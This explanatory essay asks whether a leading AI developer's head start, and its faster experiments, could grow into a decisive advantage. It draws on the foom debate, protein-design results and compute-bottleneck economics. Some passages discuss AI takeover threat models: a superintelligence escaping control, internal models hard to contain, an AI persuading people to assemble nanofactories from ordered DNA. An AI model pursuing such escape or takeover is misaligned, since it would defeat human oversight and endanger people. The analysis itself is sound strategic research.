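# Head starts in AI and the advantage of experimenting first

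## The argument and its terms

A head start in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time between one developer reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it. During that time, the first developer (the leader) has a model that the others (the followers) will not match for some months. The leader can use that model for its own coding and research, and try things the followers cannot yet try. The question is what the leader can learn in those months that the followers cannot, and whether that learning could keep it ahead permanently.

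OpenAI was in this position in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding tool Codex, wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. In the post, which Liberty (2026) reproduces in *Living One Model Ahead*, he said productivity rose so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that computing power had increased by then as well as use of Codex. Sottiaux's remark is one manager's view of his own product schedule. It suggests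 that a head start of some months can become a longer one, but doesn't show how much of the gain rivals got once they could use Astra too.

The private period may also grow longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people at both are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model that is never sold can still run experiments, and it gives rivals much less to study.

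### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". He asked separately whether the holder would use this position to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

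Most leads in business fall far short of total dominance. Even the company with the largest market share has competitors, customers who can leave and laws to obey. A first-mover advantage is the benefit of arriving early. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists its usual sources: patents or secrecy, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data or talent. Late movers benefit too, because they can free-ride on the front-runner's research and enter when the market and the regulations are clearer. Some of the business literature concludes that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. The paper adds that much talk of an AI race assumes a finishing line, when the race may be perpetual, with companies always trying to stay ahead of each other. A head start in such a race can last for years without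 settling who wins. RAND, an American research organisation, uses another term, decisive economic advantage, for a competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

A military edge comes closer to Bostrom's concept. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will have a "decisive military advantage". He contrasts this with a lead in stealth or hypersonic missiles, which a rival can offset with strengths elsewhere. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats such phrases as other names for Bostrom's concept and doubts that being much more powerful is enough to achieve it. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq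 but failed to impose the governments it wanted. However, Mateusz requires domination at an acceptable moral cost, which Bostrom's definition does not. History also has cases that point the other way. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group that KatjaGrace hosted in 2014, one participant cited the few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro who brought down empires of millions. Others answered that disease and many local allies helped the Spaniards, so this case does not isolate the effect of technology.

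### Whose advantage

The holder of a head start could be a firm, a state or an AI system, and each has different opponents. A firm has to deal with its own government before any other. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in the same reading group, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise in productivity, and would command a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. He made an exception for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research capacity became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90%, provided nobody had foreseen the change.

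*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. Vetting at release would not by itself cover a model that a company uses only in-house, but officials who know that such models exist can ask about them. Bostrom also expected states to nationalise any project that looked close to a breakthrough. If a firm's lead grows large enough to matter, it is therefore likely to become its government's lead, by agreement or otherwise.

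A state has armed forces and can compel firms to cooperate, but its opponents are other states, some with nuclear weapons. The remaining candidate is the AI system itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the international hierarchy in place of the state that won the race to build it.

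### From UberTool to *Superintelligence*

The dispute over whether one project could leave everyone else behind took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", and by fast he meant weeks or hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes the passage.

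Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the best ones to itself and comes into the open only when it can undercut most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team astonished an audience in 1968 with the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team didn't displace anyone. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need a few key ideas plus thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a developer working in secret cuts itself off from many of the insights it needs.

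Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrites its own design differs from a team with good tools because its output directly changes the system doing the improving. He also expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that one program could not use what another had learned. He granted that this would hold only as long as designs stayed so different.

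For Hanson, the "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether growth happens inside one project or across the whole sector. If developers share standards and AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the sector may grow very fast, but it is hard to see one project getting far ahead. One project could get far ahead if progress came from a series of deep design insights. Even then, Hanson estimated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Neither man had data to settle how much of the problem was insight and how much was detail.

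Bostrom recast the dispute as a question of timing. He looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War and found that the gap between the first country and the second ranged from one month, for human spaceflight, to sixty, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. He then gave an example of how an ordinary gap could become decisive. Suppose an AI needs a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself and three more after that. A leader six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence while its follower is still three months from doing most of its own improvement. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become enormous because progress is so much faster in the last few months than in the first.

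### Four kinds of experiment

None of these accounts covers in much detail how the leader learns. Here, an experiment, or trial, means any action taken to find out something that reasoning and existing data do not settle. Experiments differ in cycle time (how long one round takes from design to usable result), how much rivals can see, and how damaging a failure is. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

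| Kind | Examples | Cycle time | Visibility to rivals | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on computers | Small training runs, tests of an algorithm, simulations | Hours to weeks | Low while results stay in-house | Usually wasted computing time |
| Laboratory work | Growing cells, making a new material, building a prototype | Days to months | Low to moderate; purchases and buildings leave traces | Lost samples, sometimes an accident |
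| Field trials and deployment | A weapons test, robots in a working factory, release to users | Weeks to years | High | Public accidents, lost trust, new regulation |
| One-shot actions | A disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces | No second round | Complete once under way | Retaliation or war |

More computing power and better AI most directly shorten experiments run on computers. In a laboratory they help researchers choose what to test, but cells take just as long to grow. Field trials reveal things that no simulation contains, such as what users do with a product or how a weapon behaves in bad weather, but rivals can learn from them too. The leader cannot rehearse a one-shot action against its real target or repeat it if it fails, so it has to learn what it needs to know from the other kinds of experiment.

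Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models, so a run on a developer's own computers can turn into a public incident. A developer that holds a model back for secrecy or safety gives up most of what it would have learned from wide deployment.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a permanent lead through experiments can be set out like this:

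1. Progress towards decisive capabilities still needs experiments.
2. The leader can run them sooner than its followers, or run better ones.
3. What it learns speeds up its next steps by more than the followers can catch up.
4. Followers cannot cheaply see or copy the results.
5. Failed trials do not cancel the gain.
6. The leader can turn the result into power before others respond.

The argument depends on all six premises. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should consider the conclusion about 26% likely.

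The most common doubts concern premise 6, that a lead can be turned into power. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Slower progress would also give outsiders more opportunity to respond. When Hanson remarked that a two-year foom, if visible after one year, might leave the world a year to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sketches a slower scenario in which people can test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board before the dangerous ones arrive, and no single actor controls the outcome.

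Other sceptics expect the results to leak (premise 4). Rendall and his co-authors mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and Hanson named leaks and shared standards among the forces that keep competitors close together. Bostrom agreed that imitation works against a leader, but a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

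Hanson also doubted that learning would keep producing more learning (premise 3), since people make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. People who fear losing control of the systems under test worry that failures could cancel the gain (premise 5). Mills's sources describe internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain, and Anthropic told her that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay uses up some of a leader's head start. Few people dispute that the leader can experiment sooner (premise 2), but a follower with more computing power might run enough extra trials to make up for a weaker model.

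The need for experiments (premise 1) is different because many who reject it worry more about a runaway lead. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need less data than a human does. If he is right, a leader could reason its way to decisive capabilities with few experiments and would only need to be first.

Heavy dependence on experiments can therefore slow the leader down, but it can also protect its lead for as long as the results stay secret. Suppose a capability takes ten rounds of three-month trials, which smarter AI cannot shorten, and the leader starts six months early. The leader needs two and a half years, which gives other states a long time to notice and react. A follower that has to repeat every round finishes six months after the leader. But if it can learn the result of each round within a month of the leader, it finishes about one month behind.

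## How much trial and error a more capable AI would need

Premise 1 is that progress towards decisive capabilities still needs experiments. Better reasoning can replace an experiment when existing data already contain the answer, but people disagree about how often that happens. The disagreement matters most in fields such as biology, manufacturing and weapons, where an AI has to act on the physical world and physical processes do not speed up when the AI does.

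### The case for thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky made the case in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, people see the stars flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, for about a month and a half. The 4.2 million bits seem to form a picture from a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later and rules out one of the two leading theories. The third forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. The senders turn out to be less clever than people and to live far more slowly. Within three of the senders' days, humanity gets onto their computer network, has their laboratories make tiny machines and gains the power to act in their world.

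Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third frame. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, since one bit of data can on average do no better than halve the remaining possibilities, but twenty well-chosen bits could still single out one theory in a million. His later essay *AGI Ruin* applies the idea to a real-world plan that has no room for years of failed prototypes. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the results into the beginnings of a microscopic factory.

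Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book-length version of the wider argument in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website answers the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and starts with a concession. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the ride to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. No car can bring it below the hour in the shop. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would face the same limit if experiments took as long as before. However, a good thinker can also shorten the time in the shop:

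- **Reuse data.** Earlier observations may already contain the answer.
- **Simulate.** Some AIs learn to control robots entirely in simulation.
- **Use quicker tests.** Many fast, unreliable tests in parallel can be as informative as one slow, reliable test.
- **Combine tests.** One complicated experiment can address several questions if the AI can untangle the results.
- **Build faster equipment.** A laboratory might make one bacterium that produces every candidate drug, instead of making each drug separately.
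- **Hedge.** A device that works under all ten of the best guesses makes it unnecessary to find out which guess is right.

Reusing data, simulating and hedging avoid the need for trials. The other methods still need trials, but they get more out of each one or finish sooner.

The site's main historical evidence is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. People do find ways around a slow step, but thirteen years instead of fifteen is a modest saving, and engineers had to build and test the improved equipment.

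Einstein is the other example. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as general relativity predicts. If Anyone Builds It counts an eight-year wait for this test and argues that the wait blocked no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct amount of bending. He had corrected the figure by theory alone by the time he finished general relativity in 1915, which supports the site's argument. But he could do without a new experiment partly because astronomers had already spent a very long time measuring the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which is only about a hundredth of a degree per century.

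*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a rule of thumb links an action to a goal in a particular environment. Anyone who knows the goal and how the environment works can in principle calculate the rule, so practice adds no information. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening. Practice is useful because it is often the easiest way to find out how an environment works.

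In a reply to critics, the essay's author granted that the rules of real environments are hidden. An engineer could get a rocket to fly the first time without full-scale prototypes, but would still need small experiments to learn the physics, and this would usually cost far more than building prototypes. The claim is therefore that thought and small experiments can sometimes replace tests of the real thing, which is weaker than saying no experiments are needed.

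### What existing data leave out

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to the claim about the falling apple by pointing out how weakly apples attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. On a webcam, both apples fall at the same rate and do not move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction only with purpose-built equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

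More video would hardly help, because later frames would add almost nothing to the first 2,000. Yudkowsky's limit concerns how many bits the data contain, and titotal objects that those bits may be irrelevant to the question. The objection holds for the apple, although Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity as one hypothesis. It is less relevant to what a real AI could deduce, because a real AI has the scientific literature, as titotal accepts. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans read the aliens' physics papers before they build anything.

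*Contra EY can AGI destroy us without trial and error*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, looks at how long new technologies have taken to develop. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production began 23 years later. Forty years passed between Einstein's first paper on relativity and the atomic bomb. The post predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human workers.

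Those histories overstate the need for trials. One commenter pointed out that about 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, about fifteen years after the first flight. Nobody knew about nuclear fission until 1938, and the Manhattan Project then took about three years to build the bomb. Calendar time includes years when nobody was trying, money was short or people were still thinking, and a faster thinker could save much of that time.

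Another commenter on the post thought the crux was simulation. If an AI can simulate a physical system accurately enough, it needs no laboratory. Physicists know the relevant laws, but the computation needed to apply them exactly can grow exponentially with the number of particles. A full description of 300 interacting particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that scientists therefore describe many complex systems with approximate models, which they check against experiments.

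The reply is that an AI doesn't have to solve the general problem, because it can avoid designs whose behaviour is hard to predict, keep backup plans and learn shortcuts from data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured instead of simulating every atom. Its success is evidence that an AI can use the results of old experiments in place of new ones.

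A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argued that no intelligence could play a pinball table at expert level after seeing only a photograph, because it would not show the worn bumpers or the uneven patches. A person learns about these over thousands of games. A machine could roll the ball across the table from several directions, film it and calculate the rest, so it would need far fewer trials, but still some. The commenter thought the real disagreement was whether an AI could compress 500 years of research into five weeks or into fifty years, and added that the final state would be the same either way. For two rivals a few months apart, the speed may decide which one reaches that state first.

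### When the missing data come from people

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the objection beyond physics. Reed argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that most work has no material to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of someone doing it and the results. Code is an exception because the text online is the work itself.

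An AI company could write its own tests for the missing skills, but it would struggle to know whether they measured the right thing. Reed's example is SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulation has a further problem when success depends on customers, voters or enemies. They reveal their preferences only when they make real choices, so a simulator has nothing to copy.

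Reed considers two replies. One is that better AIs will learn from fewer examples, but this does not help when there are no examples at all. The other is that an AI could be deployed knowing little about a job and learn it very quickly, as capable people do. Reed doubts that developers could recognise a good method of learning without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This doubt is harder to accept, because people have learned to fly aircraft and write software although evolution did not prepare them for either, and a method that works across many kinds of computer task might also work for other jobs. Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess.

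The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their examples is the self-driving car, which took many years of driving on real roads to get from working prototypes to a service without human drivers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is between the two camps. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he listed several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the outside world and the need for data. He expected AI to find ways around some of them over time. He forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in about a decade, a five- to tenfold speed-up. At that rate, the work that AI cannot shorten would take at most 10 to 20% of the time biology takes now. This would transform medicine but still require years of laboratory work.

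### Trials, rounds and cycle time

"Fewer experiments" can mean three different things. The number of trials is how many things someone tests. The number of rounds is how many times they must wait for results before choosing what to test next. Cycle time, as before, is how long each round takes. If all the trials in a round run side by side, then:

total time = number of rounds × cycle time

The number of trials affects the cost, but it affects the time only if it changes the number of rounds or the length of a round.

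In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five human proteins, and a partner laboratory made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and removed weak candidates before the test, so the result reflects the combined tools, not GPT-6.2 alone.

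If every design has the same independent chance *p* of working, it takes an average of 1/*p* designs, or about nine, to get one success. Someone who tested one design at a time would therefore need about nine rounds on average. Someone who tested 20 at once would have a 90% chance of at least one success in a single round (1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰). Testing 20 at once uses about twice as many designs but takes about a ninth of the time.

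The overall success rate is misleading for any single target because success varied widely between targets. The table assumes each target received an equal share of the designs, about 64.

| Target | Designs that bound | Estimated success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 | Designs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | Over 99% | 8 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% | 18 |
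| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% | 29 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% | 49 |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 27% | 148 |

On these estimates, 20 designs give an average chance of about 72% across the five targets, well below 90%. The figure for TrkA rests on one success and could easily be several times too high or too low. A medicine also has to do more than bind, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity.

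*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a higher rate at Anthropic. Claude models received a written protocol and basic facts about each target. They chose where to bind, ran open-source design tools and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, as did 49% of the designs that Claude had ranked first. Early projects in this field screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that bound, whereas recent methods need tens to hundreds.

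The number of trials has therefore fallen by a factor of at least a hundred or so. The wait for results has fallen much less, because laboratories can screen many designs at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that physical testing still takes weeks, whatever software is used. If design takes two days and testing takes three weeks, an AI that designed instantly would shorten each round by less than a tenth.

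Anthropic's project also depended on earlier experiments. To check the method for ranking candidates, Shanehsazzadeh used 3,532 designs that other researchers had already tested. Laboratory tests can be inconclusive. One of the original 16 targets clumped together during testing, so neither laboratory could tell whether any of the 120 designs for it worked.

### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten each round of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to laboratory robots. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next mixtures.

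According to Scientific American, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. The system averaged about 600 tests a day. Such reactions usually take hours, so the robots must have run many of them in parallel. Automation can also remove the delay while results wait for someone to read them and plan the next batch, but it does not make the reactions faster.

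In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 worked on molecular cloning, a standard way of copying DNA. It made the method 79 times as efficient, but only over multiple rounds of experiments, using the results of earlier rounds. Both projects suited fast iteration because the reactions were small and success was easy to measure. A study of ageing in mice, for example, would gain much less from robots.

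Tests on a computer are not yet a good substitute for laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes a model built for protein engineering, calls such tests "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein.

### Which fields need experiments most

The need for experiments varies a great deal between fields. The times below are rough.

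| Field | What an AI can settle on a computer | What still needs a trial | Length of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a proof is correct | Nothing physical | Seconds to hours |
| Software | Whether code runs and passes its tests | Whether it works well for real users | Minutes for tests, weeks for users |
| Protein design | Likely shapes and binding sites | Whether the protein binds and does its job | Days to weeks |
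| Medicine | Which drugs look promising | Safety and benefit in animals and people | Months to years |
| Manufacturing | Product designs and factory layouts | Faults, wear and output at full scale | Weeks to months |
| Weapons | Designs and much of the physics | Reliability in the field and the enemy's response | Weeks to years |

In 2026 AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures without any physical test, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Software also needs little physical testing, but people still develop it by trial and error. A commenter on *Contra EY can AGI destroy us without trial and error* observed that almost every software failure looks avoidable in hindsight, yet nobody can build a large system without many failures. An AI that made fewer mistakes could skip many of those trials, because the information it needed was already available.

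Medicine is harder to speed up. If a drug is supposed to prevent a disease over five years, testing it takes five years unless some early sign reliably predicts the outcome. Another commenter, on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, pointed out that machine learning has reduced the failure rate of candidate drugs but most still fail, mainly in studies of rats and mice.

Each round of trial and error can also be slow in manufacturing. A new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product, so a design that needs five attempts in a row takes between 16 months and more than two years. How well a weapon works depends partly on how an opponent adapts to it. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

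Thinking saves the least time in the fields at the bottom of the table, which are also the ones that matter most for military power. Cyber-attack is an exception because it is mostly software. A developer can practise privately, many times a day, on copies of the systems it wants to break into.

### What this means for a lead

If developing a decisive capability takes few experiments, a leader can use its head start quickly and quietly. It might go from a new model to a working design in a few weeks, and its orders to outside laboratories could look like any other customer's. Rivals would see few signs of the work and have little time to respond.

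If the capability needs many experiments, the leader has to find laboratories, factories or test ranges, and people to run them. A commenter on *Contra EY can AGI destroy us without trial and error* thought an AI with human cooperation could do research much faster than people do, but that a need for secrecy might be a big constraint. A company or a government faces the same trade-off between speed and secrecy.

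A better model does not always save much time. Suppose 27% of the leader's designs work and 11% of the follower's, and both test 20 at a time in rounds of three weeks. Each will probably succeed in the first round, so the leader finishes only about two days sooner on average. If the problem is much harder and the rates are 1% and 0.1%, the leader needs five or six rounds on average, or about 16 weeks, and the follower needs about fifty, or nearly three years.

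The follower can close almost all of that gap by testing more designs. With 200 in each round, it has about the same chance per round as the leader has with 20. This works when trials are cheap and can run side by side, as with small proteins. It doesn't work well when each trial is a clinical study, a test flight or a new production line, or when each result determines what to try next. A better model therefore gains its owner the most time where trials are expensive and rounds are long. Those are often the trials that rivals can most easily see.

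## Whether experiments on AI let the leader speed up its own research

Premise 2 is that the leader can run experiments sooner than its followers, or run better ones. This is most likely to hold for research on AI itself, because experiments on computers are quick and easy to hide. A developer with a better model can also use it to write the code, start the runs and read the results. But each run also needs chips, and having a better model doesn't give the developer more of them. Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a company has far more research labour than before but about the same computing power.

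### What an experiment on AI looks like

The simplest experiment is a small training run. To test a new way of mixing training data, for example, a researcher trains one small model with it and one without, then compares them. In an ablation, the researcher removes one part of a working system and measures how much worse the system gets. A scaling test checks whether an idea that helps small models would also help a large one. Researchers usually train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned model.

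Researchers need a score that means the same thing for models of every size. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, they use the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding, so experiments on that stage need other tests.

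Developers can do more research with the same compute if they use small runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a developer that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size of its largest model, and so can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. However, some methods may only work, or only show their value, in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if much progress depends on such methods, research could slow down a lot once a company can no longer make its training runs bigger.

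### How much computing power goes to experiments

AI companies publish little about how they divide their chips between uses. Whitfill and Wu rely on a report by the news site The Information that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. That research budget would pay for about 33 experiments that each used a hundredth of the year's training compute, or 333 that each used a thousandth.

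The true share could be well above a quarter, because a training budget can include practice runs and abandoned models, which count as experiments here. The figure also comes from one company in one year, and AI agents have since changed how companies do research.

Kaplan wrote in his post that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. If final training runs are smaller than outsiders assumed, more chips may be left for experiments and for customers. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may need many chips to find a better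 method and far fewer to use it.

### The compute bottleneck

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The one most used here has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

*Y* = (½*L*ʳ + ½*K*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is research output, *L* is research labour (people and AI agents together) and *K* is research compute. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

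Suppose a better model gives a company ten times the labour while its compute stays the same. If σ = 1, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If σ = 0.5, then *r* = −1 and output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times its old level. Even unlimited labour would only reduce the 0.05 to zero, so output could never more than double.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with fixed compute |
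|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

At low elasticities, extra researchers mostly wait for chips, while at high ones they get by with less compute by designing smaller or more informative experiments. The ceiling on output also depends on the weights. If labour had a weight of three quarters instead of a half, output at σ = 0.5 could rise up to fourfold.

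A leader with ten times its rivals' research labour could therefore have almost no advantage in output or nearly a fivefold one, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from how companies spend their money. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and these companies did. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58.

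Frontier models also became much larger over the same years, so an experiment near the frontier needed far more compute than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version that used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the second input, instead of raw compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

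The two versions disagree because they measure the price of research differently. In both, companies shift their spending from wages towards compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling relative to wages, so the shift looks like companies replacing people with a cheaper input. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. That price was rising relative to wages, so companies appear to be paying more for something they could not do without. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

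The data are too limited to settle the question, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute another way. Their data also end before AI did much of the research, so they include no company whose labour suddenly grew tenfold.

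Economists have since built more detailed models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham wrote with seven others, works through a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several notes on the subject, including one that introduces the paper (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa used the figure to estimate the gain for a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. With Cobb-Douglas weights, eight times the code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Changing the elasticity of substitution between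 coding and other work hardly alters this estimate, but if AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the gain falls to about 2 times.

Research progress depends on compute as well as labour. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, 2.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR dispute.

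AI labour also uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If a new model can do more kinds of task but needs no less compute to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. A leader might gain little labour from a very capable model that needs a lot of compute. Tadepalli's analysis leaves out the chips that experiments need, so the real constraint could be tighter than his results suggest.

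### What METR found at Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR looked for an actual speed-up from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

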